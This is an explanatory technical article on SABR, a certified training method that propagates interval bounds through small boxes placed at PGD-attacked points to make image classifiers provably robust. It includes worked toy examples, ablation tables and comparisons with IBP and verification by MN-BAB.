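# Training certifiably robust networks with small adversarial boxes (SABR)

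## Certified training and the looseness of interval bounds

SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions) trains image classifiers so that a verifier, a program that analyses a trained network, can prove them robust to small changes in the input. Müller, Eckert and colleagues at ETH Zurich introduced it in *Certified Training* (2022). For each training image, SABR runs an attack, places a small box around the point the attack finds, and trains on output bounds computed only for that box.

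SABR is a certified training method. An attacker can often make an accurate neural network mislabel an image by changing every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, producing what is called an adversarial example. Defences that only make such examples harder to find tend to fail against stronger attacks, so some researchers instead seek a mathematical proof that no change within a set limit alters the label of a given image. Such a proof is rarely possible in reasonable time for ordinary networks, and certified training aims to produce networks for which it is.

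### The robust training problem

A classifier takes an input x, here a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, computes one score, or logit, for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The perturbation ball of radius ε around x is a cube containing every input that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set ε to 2/255 or 8/255, two or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The classifier is robust at x if it predicts the true class t for every input in the ball.

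For each wrong class i, the logit difference is the score of that class minus the score of the true one, dᵢ(x) = yᵢ(x) − yₜ(x). The network classifies x correctly when all logit differences are negative. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends on nothing else:

L(x) = ln(1 + Σ exp(dᵢ(x))), summed over the wrong classes i.

The loss L approaches zero when every difference is strongly negative, and it grows when any of them rises. Standard training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of L over the training images. Robust training instead minimises the average worst-case loss, which for each image is the largest value of L anywhere in the perturbation ball. This is a min-max problem, with a search for the worst input nested inside the search for good weights.

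The inner search is the hard part. Computing the worst case exactly is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note in their summary of the field, and the running time of exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. For a tiny network, however, a reader can do it by hand. Take two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, with the single logit difference

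d(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2.5,

where ReLU(v) = max(0, v) passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero. Let the original input be (0, 0) and let ε = 1, so that the ball is the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. Call this Example A. At the original input d is −2.5 and the loss is 0.079. Where both ReLUs are on, their sum is 2x₁; where only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. None of these exceeds 2 inside the square. The true maximum of d is therefore −0.5, which the network reaches all along the edge x₁ = 1, and the worst-case loss is 0.474. Since −0.5 is negative, the input is robust.

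### Attacks give a lower bound

Adversarial training approximates the inner maximum by searching for a bad input and training on whatever the search returns. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point of the ball and repeats the step

x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′))),

in which ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, α is a step size and Π moves any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it. Each step changes every coordinate in the direction that raises the loss.

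The loss at the point where PGD ends cannot exceed the maximum over the ball, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. This bound can be loose. In Example A, if a PGD run starts in the left-hand quarter of the square, where x₁ < −|x₂|, both ReLUs are off and the gradient is zero, so the run stays at its starting point, where the loss is 0.079. A run that starts anywhere else in the square climbs to the edge x₁ = 1 and reaches the true worst case. Several random starts fix the problem here, but no number of them can prove that a network is robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with handwritten digits. The network still classified the worst image found by 200 PGD steps and 10 restarts as an "eight", but exhaustive search of the same ball found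 an image that it classified as a "two".

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks well, but their robustness is hard to prove. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at ε = 2/255, and it withstood a strong suite of attacks on 72.41% of test images. Their verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not certify any of the first ten. Ten images are a small sample, but at that rate certifying the full test set of 10,000 would be impractical.

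### Interval bounds give an upper bound

Certified training approximates the inner maximum from above. It minimises a sound bound, a value guaranteed to be at least as large as the true worst-case loss. If the bound on every logit difference is below zero, this proves that the network is robust on that input.

The cheapest way to get such a bound is interval bound propagation (IBP). It passes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network, one layer at a time. The input intervals have centre c = x and radius r = ε in each coordinate. A linear layer that computes Wx + b turns them into

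- new centre: Wc + b
- new radius: |W| r, where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value.

A ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so it maps an interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. If l < 0 < u, the neuron may be on or off depending on the input, and the ReLU is called unstable.

Gowal and colleagues estimate that the computation takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network. They also merge the last linear layer with the subtraction of the true-class score, so that IBP bounds each logit difference directly. This is tighter than bounding the two scores separately and then subtracting. Cross-entropy rises with every logit difference, so putting the upper bounds into the formula for L gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Training on this loss from the start is unstable, so they begin with ε = 0 and raise it slowly while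 shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the bound.

In Example A the first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1), so both hidden neurons have centre 0 and radius 2, which gives the interval [−2, 2]. Both ReLUs are unstable, and their output intervals are [0, 2]. The output layer adds the two and subtracts 2.5, so the interval for d is [−2.5, 1.5]. The true maximum of d is −0.5, so the input is robust, but IBP cannot prove this because its upper bound is 1.5. The IBP training loss is 1.701, more than three times the true worst-case loss.

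The error enters at the first linear layer, although both intervals there are correct. The first neuron reaches 2 at the input (1, 1), and the second reaches 2 at (1, −1). No input brings both to 2, because their sum is 2x₁ and x₁ is at most 1. The pairs of values that the two neurons can take form the diamond |u₁| + |u₂| ≤ 2, which has half the area of the surrounding box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. The output layer then adds the two upper bounds as if an input could reach the corner (2, 2) of the box.

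IBP can be loose even without ReLUs. If the output were the sum of the two hidden neurons, x₂ would cancel out and the output would be 2x₁, with radius 2. IBP gives a radius of 4 because it takes absolute values before adding, so the +x₂ of one neuron and the −x₂ of the other cannot cancel. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove more generally that in networks made only of linear layers, the exact radius uses the absolute value of the product of all weight matrices, while the IBP radius uses the product of their absolute values. Each further layer can add cancellations that IBP does not account for.

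### Verification after training

Training and final verification can use different bounding methods. Training needs a bound with usable gradients for every image in every epoch. Verification runs once, on fixed weights, so it can take minutes per image. The main metric in the field is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust over the whole perturbation ball. Standard accuracy is the share classified correctly without perturbation.

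Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, judge verifiers by soundness and completeness. A sound verifier never proves something false, and a complete one can prove every property that holds. IBP is sound but incomplete, as Example A shows. Linear relaxations such as CROWN and DeepPoly, which are mathematically the same method, are also incomplete but tighter. They enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines and trace the expressions back to the input, so that terms can cancel. For an input interval of [−2, 2], the upper line is v/2 + 1. Adding the two upper lines for Example A gives x₁ + 2, hence d ≤ 0.5, which is one unit tighter than the IBP bound but still too loose.

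MN-BAB, the verifier built by Ferrari and colleagues and used on the SABR-trained networks, closes such gaps by branch-and-bound. When a bound is inconclusive, it splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen ReLU on and one with it off, and bounds each separately. In Example A, suppose the first ReLU is off. The line for the second then gives d ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1.5, which is at most −0.5 and proves that case. With the first ReLU on, the bound stays at 0.5, so MN-BAB also splits on the second ReLU. If the second is on, d = 2x₁ − 2.5; if it is off, d = x₁ + x₂ − 2.5. Neither exceeds −0.5, so the proof is complete after three cases.

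The number of cases can double with each unstable ReLU, which is why the method struggles with networks not trained for certification. MN-BAB reduces the number of cases by adding joint constraints on several neurons. In Example A, the constraint that the two ReLU outputs never sum to more than 2 would give the bound of −0.5 without any splitting. The verifier can still run out of time on large networks. Inputs it cannot settle in time count as uncertified, so the reported certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy.

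### Tighter bounds train worse

The tighter bounds mostly do not make better training losses, though one would expect them to. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.3 with five different bounding methods, and certified each network with the method used to train it. They measured each method's tightness on one normally trained network by plotting the share of inputs certified against ε and taking the area under the curve, where a larger area means a tighter method.

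| Bounding method | Treatment of the network | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | intervals at every layer | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | linear layers exact, intervals at unstable ReLUs | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | intervals for inner layers, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | two parallel sloped lines per unstable ReLU | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | sloped line above, line of slope 0 or 1 below | 3.36 | 70.2% |

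The pattern held on three further datasets. IBP came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network tested, and CROWN-IBP (R) beat it by 0.7 points in the sixth.

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the worse results of some tighter methods to optimisation. They prove that if one method is strictly tighter than another, its best achievable certified accuracy is at least as high, so with a perfect optimiser it could not do worse. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP but trains worse, which means that gradient descent fails to find the good weights. They trace this failure to two properties of the loss. Some methods make the loss discontinuous. CROWN, for example, switches its lower line from slope 0 to slope 1 as an interval shifts across zero. In a one-neuron example, the computed lower bound drops from 1 to 0 at the switch, and the gradient before the switch does not reflect the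 drop. Other methods make the loss highly sensitive, so that it bends sharply with small weight changes and gradient descent gets stuck in poor local optima. IBP bounds, by contrast, are continuous, and they are piecewise linear along a change of the first layer's weights.

Later work supports this account. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens minor dips. DeepPoly trained with this smoothing reached 91.88% certified accuracy, against 91.23% for IBP trained without it on the same network. The gain is small, and the smoothing requires more computation. IBP remains at the core of all recent leading methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

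IBP lowers standard accuracy. In the *CTBENCH* runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, one architecture reached 91.27% with ordinary training, 88.67% with PGD and 67.49% with IBP. Example A shows part of the reason. IBP gives a loss of 1.701 for an input whose worst-case loss is 0.474, and the optimiser changes the weights to lower the score at a corner that no input reaches. Over a whole training set, such corrections do make the interval bounds tight, as Gowal and colleagues observed, but they use capacity that the network could have used to separate the classes. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, still describes the standard accuracy of the best certified networks as far from ideal. The excess in the bound depends on the width of the box that enters the first layer. Müller and colleagues changed that width and kept the interval rules.

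## One training step, from attack to loss

Müller and colleagues describe SABR as two algorithms, which both run on every training batch. The first places the small box, and the second computes the loss and updates the weights.

### Placing the small box

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, but the perturbation ball around a dark or bright image extends beyond that range. The algorithm therefore starts by clipping the ball. For every coordinate it computes two end points,

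- l = max(x − ε, 0)
- u = min(x + ε, 1)

and all later steps stay between them. It then sets the box radius

τ = λ · (u − l) / 2.

The subselection ratio λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher fixes before training. If a pixel lies at least ε away from both 0 and 1, then u − l = 2ε and τ = λε, as in the paper's main text. The pseudocode computes τ separately for every pixel, so pixels near 0 or 1 get smaller boxes. For a black pixel, the range runs from 0 to ε, so τ is λε/2. Such pixels are common on MNIST, where the background is black. At ε = 0.3, where Müller and colleagues use λ = 0.6, τ is 0.18 for a mid-grey pixel and 0.09 for a background pixel.

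SABR next runs a PGD attack, which takes eight steps and stays within the clipped ball. The step size is 0.5ε in the first four steps, 0.05ε in the next three and 0.005ε in the last. The first four steps add up to 2ε, the full width of the ball, so the attack can cross the ball before the fine steps begin. SABR runs the attack once per image, on the loss for all wrong classes together, so on CIFAR-10 one attacked point and one box serve all nine wrong classes. The attack produces a point x*, which the main text of the paper describes as the point with the highest loss, while the pseudocode keeps the point after the last step.

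A box centred on x* would often extend outside the ball, because PGD tends to end on the boundary. Müller and colleagues therefore move the centre inwards by clipping each coordinate of x* to the range from l + τ to u − τ, which gives the final centre x′. The table below shows the procedure for four pixels, in steps of 1/255, with ε = 8 and λ = 0.25.

| Original value | Clipped range | τ | Attack ends at | Centre x′ | Small box |
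|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 to 108 | 2 | 108 | 106 | 104 to 108 |
| 100 | 92 to 108 | 2 | 101 | 101 | 99 to 103 |
| 3 | 0 to 11 | 1.375 | 0 | 1.375 | 0 to 2.75 |
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 to 6 |

The box always lies inside the ball. Its centre is at least l + τ and at most u − τ, so the interval from x′ − τ to x′ + τ cannot go below l or above u.

The box also always contains x*. If x* lies between l + τ and u − τ, it is the centre. If x* lies below l + τ, the centre is l + τ and the box runs from l to l + 2τ, which includes x* because x* is at least l. The same argument holds at the upper end. The largest loss inside the small box is therefore at least as high as the loss that the attack reached. If the attack had found the worst point of the whole ball, the small box and the ball would have the same worst-case loss. PGD is not guaranteed to find that point, so the SABR loss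 is not a sound bound for the ball.

Clipping the centre also makes the boxes nest. For a fixed x*, raising λ can only move the lower end of the box down and the upper end up, so each box contains all the smaller ones. Enlarging a box never lowers its IBP upper bounds, so the loss of a given network never falls as λ rises. At λ = 0 the box shrinks to the point x*, and the loss is that of adversarial training. At λ = 1 the centre must be the middle of the clipped range, so the attack has no influence and the loss is the IBP loss. De Palma calls losses that rise continuously from the adversarial loss to the bound-based one "expressive", and reports that earlier work found this property crucial for good results. Without clipping the centre, SABR would lack this property, because a box with λ = 1 around a corner of the ball would reach points 2ε away from the image.

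At least one later method chooses its box this way. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, STAPS selects a box as SABR does, then applies an existing procedure that uses IBP for the early layers of the network and PGD for the rest.

### From the box to the loss

The training algorithm propagates the box with centre x′ and radius τ through the network and obtains an upper bound ūᵢ on each logit difference dᵢ. It then puts these bounds into the cross-entropy formula. This computation differs from IBP training only in the box that enters the first layer.

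In Example A, the inputs are not pixels, so they are not clipped to the range from 0 to 1, and τ = λ because ε = 1. Suppose the attack starts at (0.2, 0.6). The neuron x₁ + x₂ is on there and the neuron x₁ − x₂ is off, so d = x₁ + x₂ − 2.5 = −1.7, and the loss rises with both inputs. A step of 0.5 leads to (0.7, 1.1), which the attack clips to (0.7, 1), where d = −0.8. The next step leads to (1, 1), where d = −0.5. This is the true maximum over the ball, and the remaining steps stay there.

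The inward move puts the centre at (1 − λ, 1 − λ), so the small box runs from 1 − 2λ to 1 in both coordinates. For λ = 0.25 this is the square from 0.5 to 1, with centre (0.75, 0.75). The IBP rules then give:

- x₁ + x₂ has centre 1.5 and radius 0.5, hence the interval [1, 2]. The ReLU is on throughout and leaves it unchanged.
- x₁ − x₂ has centre 0 and radius 0.5, hence the interval [−0.5, 0.5]. The ReLU is unstable, and its output interval is [0, 0.5].
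- The upper bound on d is 2 + 0.5 − 2.5 = 0.

For general λ, the upper ends of the two ReLU outputs are 2 and 2λ, so the bound on d is 2λ − 0.5.

| λ | Small box, each coordinate | Upper bound on d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (adversarial training) | the point 1 | −0.5 | 0.474 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 to 1 | −0.3 | 0.554 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.974 |
| 1 (IBP) | −1 to 1 | 1.5 | 1.701 |

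Every box in the table contains (1, 1), so the true worst-case loss is 0.474 in each row. Any excess is error from the interval rules, which again add two maxima that occur at different inputs. Within the box, x₁ + x₂ reaches its maximum of 2 only at the corner (1, 1), while x₁ − x₂ reaches its maximum of 2λ only at (1, 1 − 2λ). These corners are 2λ apart, which is also the error in d. The computed loss exceeds the true worst case by 0.080 at λ = 0.1 and by 1.227 at λ = 1.

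### The weight update

The algorithm adds an ℓ1 penalty to this loss, which is a small factor times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It then moves the weights against the gradient of the total. The pseudocode shows a plain gradient step, but in the experiments Müller and colleagues use Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

The gradient shows how the box changes training. Take a first-layer neuron with weights w, and let τ be the same in every coordinate. The upper end of its input interval, leaving out the bias, is

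w · x′ + τ · Σ |wⱼ|.

The gradient of this expression with respect to the weights is x′ + τ · sign(w). Ordinary training on the single input x′ would give only the first term. The second term is the gradient of an ℓ1 penalty of strength τ, which pulls every weight towards zero regardless of the image. A larger box strengthens this pull. It also weakens the influence of the attacked point, because the centre of the box has to move inwards.

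The neuron x₁ − x₂ in Example A, with weights 1 and −1, shows the difference. With λ = 1 the centre is (0, 0), so only the term that pulls the weights towards zero remains. The gradient is (1, −1), and a gradient descent step shrinks both weights. With λ = 0.1 the gradient is (0.9, 0.9) + (0.1, −0.1) = (1, 0.8). A gradient descent step then lowers the weight on x₁ but makes the weight on x₂ more negative, which reduces the neuron's output near the attacked corner. Cross-entropy also scales the gradient by 0.818 for λ = 1 and by 0.426 for λ = 0.1, so the IBP update (λ = 1) is larger.

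Adversarial training, the case λ = 0, gives this neuron no gradient, because its input at (1, 1) is exactly 0 and the usual convention sets the ReLU's derivative there to 0. Even a very small box makes the ReLU unstable and gives the neuron a gradient. SABR therefore also trains neurons that are off at the attacked point but could turn on nearby.

The explicit ℓ1 penalty is weak by comparison. Müller and colleagues use a factor of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, and none for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues varied the factor for IBP training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Certified accuracy was 55.45% without the penalty, 55.99% with a factor of 10⁻⁶ and 54.11% with 5 · 10⁻⁶. They use the penalty mainly to reduce overfitting, after finding that networks trained with published settings often overfit strongly.

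### Testing the parts one by one

Müller and colleagues replaced one component of the step at a time and trained a CIFAR-10 network for each variant, with ε = 2/255 and λ = 0.05. They report results on the first 1,000 test images, so one percentage point equals ten images.

| Variant | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SABR | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Box centred on the original image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
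| Box at a random place in the ball | 84.1% | 28.3% |
| Single-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| No inward move of the centre | 80.0% | 61.9% |
| CROWN-IBP bounds instead of IBP | 80.3% | 56.7% |

The variant that centres the small box on the original image needs no attack. It amounts to IBP training with a perturbation radius of 0.1/255, a twentieth of the radius that the verifier later checks. The network gains 2.1 points of standard accuracy, but its certified accuracy falls by more than half, so a small box is not enough by itself.

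With a random centre, the box can lie anywhere in the ball, so the network trains on inputs away from the original image. Certified accuracy is still only 28.3%, which suggests that the box has to lie where the loss is high, and random placement is unlikely to put it there. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so covering the ball with boxes a twentieth as wide would take 20^3,072 boxes. Müller and colleagues point out that earlier work covered the whole set of allowed changes with smaller regions for adversarial patches and geometric changes to an image. In those settings the number of regions grows in proportion to the input size or stays constant, but for changes to every pixel it grows exponentially.

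Müller and colleagues compared the IBP loss of boxes around original images with that of boxes around attacked points, using one network trained with IBP and one trained with SABR. The boxes around attacked points had higher loss, and the difference was largest for small boxes. But this difference was much smaller than the difference in loss between the two networks.

A single-step variant of the attack computes one gradient at the original image and moves every coordinate by ε − τ in the direction of its sign, so the resulting box already lies inside the ball. Certified accuracy is 2.8 points lower than with the eight-step attack according to the paper's table, but 3.2 points lower according to its text. Most of the benefit of an attacked centre thus comes from a single gradient computation.

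Later recipes do not always use stronger attacks either. In their retuned SABR runs, Mao and colleagues restart the attack three times, with eight steps for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but one for TinyImageNet, a set of colour photographs in 200 classes. For MTL-IBP, a method that trains on a weighted sum of the PGD loss and the IBP loss, they found that using more than one attack step lowers certified accuracy in most settings.

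If the centre stays at x* instead of moving inward, the box can stick out of the ball by 0.05ε. Without the move, certified accuracy was 0.9 points higher and standard accuracy 0.4 points lower, which Müller and colleagues attribute to slightly stronger regularisation, meaning a stronger constraint on the weights. These differences are only nine and four images, too few to say which variant is better. But because the results are so close, the inward move is not what makes SABR work at small λ. Training on a region somewhat larger than the one to be certified can also help. When Mao and colleagues tuned SABR for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they tried training radii of 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times the test radius, and the largest, 3/255, gave the best result.

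**CROWN-IBP bounds.** The last variant keeps the box and replaces its interval bounds with CROWN-IBP bounds, which are generally tighter. Standard accuracy hardly changes, but certified accuracy falls by 4.3 points. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter bounds often give worse training results on whole perturbation balls, and the same happens here on a box with a twentieth of the radius. IBP's error is smaller on such a box, so a tighter method can improve less on it. The experiment does not show whether discontinuity or sensitivity of the loss caused the drop.

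### Shrinking the output of unstable ReLUs

Müller and colleagues also change the interval rule for ReLUs, but only for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. If the input interval of a ReLU runs from l < 0 to u > 0, IBP gives the output interval [0, u]. The modified rule multiplies the centre and radius of this output by a shrinking coefficient of 0.8, so the interval becomes [0, 0.8u]. ReLUs that are always on or always off within the box keep the normal rule.

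In Example A with λ = 0.1, the neuron x₁ − x₂ has the input interval [−0.2, 0.2]. Its output interval shrinks from [0, 0.2] to [0, 0.16], the bound on d falls from −0.3 to −0.34, and the loss falls from 0.554 to 0.538. This shrinking can accumulate in deeper networks. The paper's standard architecture has six ReLU layers, so a contribution that passes through an unstable neuron in each layer and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 each time keeps about a quarter of its size (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

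The shrunken interval leaves out values that the neuron can take. For example, the input (1, 0.8) lies in the small box and gives x₁ − x₂ = 0.2, which is outside [0, 0.16]. Shrinking therefore makes the computed bounds unsound even for the small box. This does not affect the certificates, because MN-BAB analyses the trained network with sound bounds over the whole perturbation ball.

It is hard to tell how much shrinking contributes to the published result, because the ablation has no row for it and the main CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 uses a λ of 0.1, while the networks in the ablation use 0.05. Mao and colleagues kept the shrinking coefficient of 0.8 for this benchmark without testing other values, and likewise used no shrinking elsewhere.

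### Schedule and batch normalisation

As in IBP training, Müller and colleagues increase ε gradually. They train for one epoch, a pass through the training data, with ε = 0, then raise ε to its final value over 80 epochs, or over 20 on MNIST. Since λ stays constant, the small box grows in proportion to ε. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this schedule leaves 79 of the 160 epochs for training at the full radius. They start with a learning rate of 0.0005 and divide it by five after epoch 120 and again after epoch 140.

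| Benchmark | Epochs of rising ε | Total epochs | ℓ1 factor | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 20 | 70 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 h 23 min |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 20 | 70 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 h 20 min |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 80 | 160 | 10⁻⁶ | 7 h 6 min |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 80 | 180 | 0 | 7 h 20 min |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 80 | 180 | 10⁻⁶ | 57 h 24 min |

The times are for one NVIDIA RTX 2080Ti graphics card. The network, CNN7, has five convolutional layers, a fully connected layer with 512 neurons and an output layer. Müller and colleagues took most of the remaining settings from earlier IBP work by Shi and colleagues. These include initial weights that keep interval widths from growing too fast across layers, and an extra loss term during warm-up that controls how many ReLUs are on, off or unstable. SABR computes this term on the small boxes.

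A batch normalisation layer shifts and scales each channel by a mean and a standard deviation. These statistics usually come from the current batch during training and from a running average at test time. A SABR step runs the network on both attacked points and boxes, which would give different statistics. Müller and colleagues take the statistics from the unperturbed images. With these fixed, the layer only multiplies and adds constants, so IBP can treat it as a linear layer. During the attack they switch the layers to test mode, so the attack searches a slightly different network from the one whose bounds enter the loss.

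Mao and colleagues found that such mismatches were a common flaw in certified training code. Statistics often changed more than once within one weight update, and programs that split a large batch into parts normalised each part separately. Their own library computes the statistics once, from the full batch of clean images, and uses them for both the attack and the bounds. This also allows them to mix the ordinary loss on clean images into training. Their best SABR recipe for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 weights that loss at 0.3 and the SABR loss at 0.7.

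The repair alone may not change much. For IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new code, and further tuning raised it to 93.80%. Mao and colleagues add that the effects of the code and the tuning cannot be separated cleanly, because the new code can use settings that the older code could not.

### Computing cost

The attack takes most of the compute in a SABR step. Let T be the compute for an ordinary training step, which is one forward and one backward pass. According to Mao and colleagues, IBP takes 2T, adversarial training with M attack steps takes (M + 1)T, and SABR takes (M + 2)T. The original SABR recipe uses eight attack steps, so it takes 10T, five times as much as IBP but only a ninth more than adversarial training with the same attack.

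In the *CTBENCH* runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR took about 6.7 hours to train and IBP about 3.3, on the same type of graphics card. At 8/255, SABR took about 11.4 hours and IBP about 3.1. The formula predicts much larger ratios for these runs, since three restarts triple the number of attack steps. Work common to all methods, such as loading data, may explain part of the discrepancy.

Verification can take longer than training. Müller and colleagues report about 28 hours of MN-BAB computation for CIFAR-10 and 34 for MNIST on an NVIDIA Titan RTX. TinyImageNet, by far the slowest benchmark to train on, needed only about two hours of verification.

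## Why the loss is not an upper bound on the worst case

The SABR loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss inside the small box. The network may do worse elsewhere in the perturbation ball, so the SABR loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss. IBP training uses the same interval rules but starts from the whole ball, so its loss is always an upper bound.

### The ordering of the losses

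Take a fixed network and a fixed image. Let L_att be the loss at the attacked point x*, L_SABR the SABR loss without shrinking, L_IBP the IBP loss on the whole ball, and L_worst the true worst-case loss. Then

- L_att ≤ L_SABR ≤ L_IBP
- L_att ≤ L_worst ≤ L_IBP.

The lower half of the first line holds because the small box always contains x*. Interval bounds are sound for the box they start from, so the upper bound ūᵢ is at least dᵢ(x*) for every wrong class i. The loss computed from these bounds is therefore at least the loss at x*.

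The upper half holds because the ball contains the small box, and enlarging a box never tightens its interval bounds. In a linear layer, the upper end of an output interval is a sum in which each positive weight multiplies the upper end of its input interval and each negative weight multiplies the lower end. If the input intervals widen, this sum cannot fall, and by the same argument the lower end cannot rise. ReLU is a nondecreasing function, so it also preserves the nesting. At every layer, the intervals computed from the small box therefore lie inside those computed from the ball.

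The second line holds because x* lies in the ball, so the maximum over the ball is at least L_att. IBP on the whole ball is sound, so its loss is at least that maximum.

The proof assumes nothing about x* except that it lies in the ball. It therefore still holds even though the attack and the bounds use batch normalisation differently, provided that L_att is the loss at x* in the network for which the bounds are computed.

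L_SABR and L_worst both lie between L_att and L_IBP, but neither is always larger. In Example A, the attack finds the worst point, and L_SABR exceeds L_worst for every λ above 0. L_SABR can also be smaller than L_worst, even for a network with a single input.

### Two errors of opposite sign

Let Example B be the network

d(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) − 1.5,

with original input 0 and ε = 1, so that the ball is the interval from −1 to 1. At 0, d is −1.5 and the network classifies the input correctly. To the right, d rises to −0.5 at x = 1. To the left it rises twice as fast, to 0.5 at x = −1. The true maximum is 0.5, the worst-case loss is 0.974, and the input is not robust.

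If a PGD attack starts at a positive x, the slope is positive, so the attack moves right and ends at x = 1, where the loss is 0.474. It cannot cross to negative x, because the loss falls as x decreases toward 0. SABR then places the small box from 1 − 2λ to 1.

For λ up to 0.5, the box contains no negative inputs, so ReLU(−x) is 0, ReLU(x) is at most 1, and the bound on d is −0.5. This is the exact maximum over the box, but the maximum over the ball is 0.5, so the bound is too low by 1. For larger λ, the box includes negative inputs, ReLU(−x) has an upper bound of 2λ − 1, and the bound on d is 1 + 2(2λ − 1) − 1.5 = 4λ − 2.5. This bound equals the maximum over the ball at λ = 0.75 and rises to 1.5 at λ = 1.

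The table splits the error of this bound into two parts. Interval looseness is the bound minus the largest d inside the small box. The omission error, which is never positive, is the largest d inside the small box minus the largest d in the ball.

| λ | Small box | Largest d in the box | Bound on d | Interval looseness | Omission error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
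| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 to 1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 to 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 to 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

IBP is loose for the same reason as in Example A. It adds the value of ReLU(x) at the right end of the box to the value of ReLU(−x) at the left end, though no single input produces both.

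At λ = 0.75 the bound is exact only because two errors cancel. The box stops at −0.5 and leaves out the worst input, and the interval rules overshoot by the same amount.

Each of the two errors comes from one of SABR's two approximations. Using PGD instead of an exact search to place the box can cause omission, and using IBP instead of the exact maximum over the box can cause looseness.

Whether SABR misses the worst case also depends on where PGD starts. The starting point is uniformly random, so in Example B half of all runs start on the negative side and end at x = −1. For λ up to 0.5, the SABR loss in these runs is 0.974, the true worst-case loss. Training over many epochs will include runs that reach each end, so with a small box the average loss on this image would be 0.724, between the loss at the harmless end and the true worst case.

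For any image and any attacked point, some λ makes the SABR loss equal the worst-case loss, because the SABR loss moves continuously from L_att to L_IBP as λ goes from 0 to 1, and L_worst lies between them. That λ is 0 in Example A, and in Example B it is either 0.75 or any value up to 0.5, depending on where the attack starts. Training uses one λ for all images, so the SABR loss will be too high on some and too low on others.

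### When the bound is sound

At λ = 1, SABR is the same as IBP training, so its loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For smaller λ, this still holds whenever the box contains a point where the worst case occurs.

That condition is hard to meet exactly. If the only worst point is a corner of the ball, every pixel value there is at one end of its allowed range. An attack that pushes one value to the opposite end produces a box that misses the corner for every λ below 1, because the box does not reach the other side in that coordinate. On CIFAR-10 the attack would have to choose the correct side for all 3,072 values. However, a wrong choice for a value that hardly affects the output has little effect on the loss, and looseness in the bound may make up for it. The SABR loss can therefore exceed the worst-case loss even when the box misses the worst point, as it does in Example B for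 λ above 0.75.

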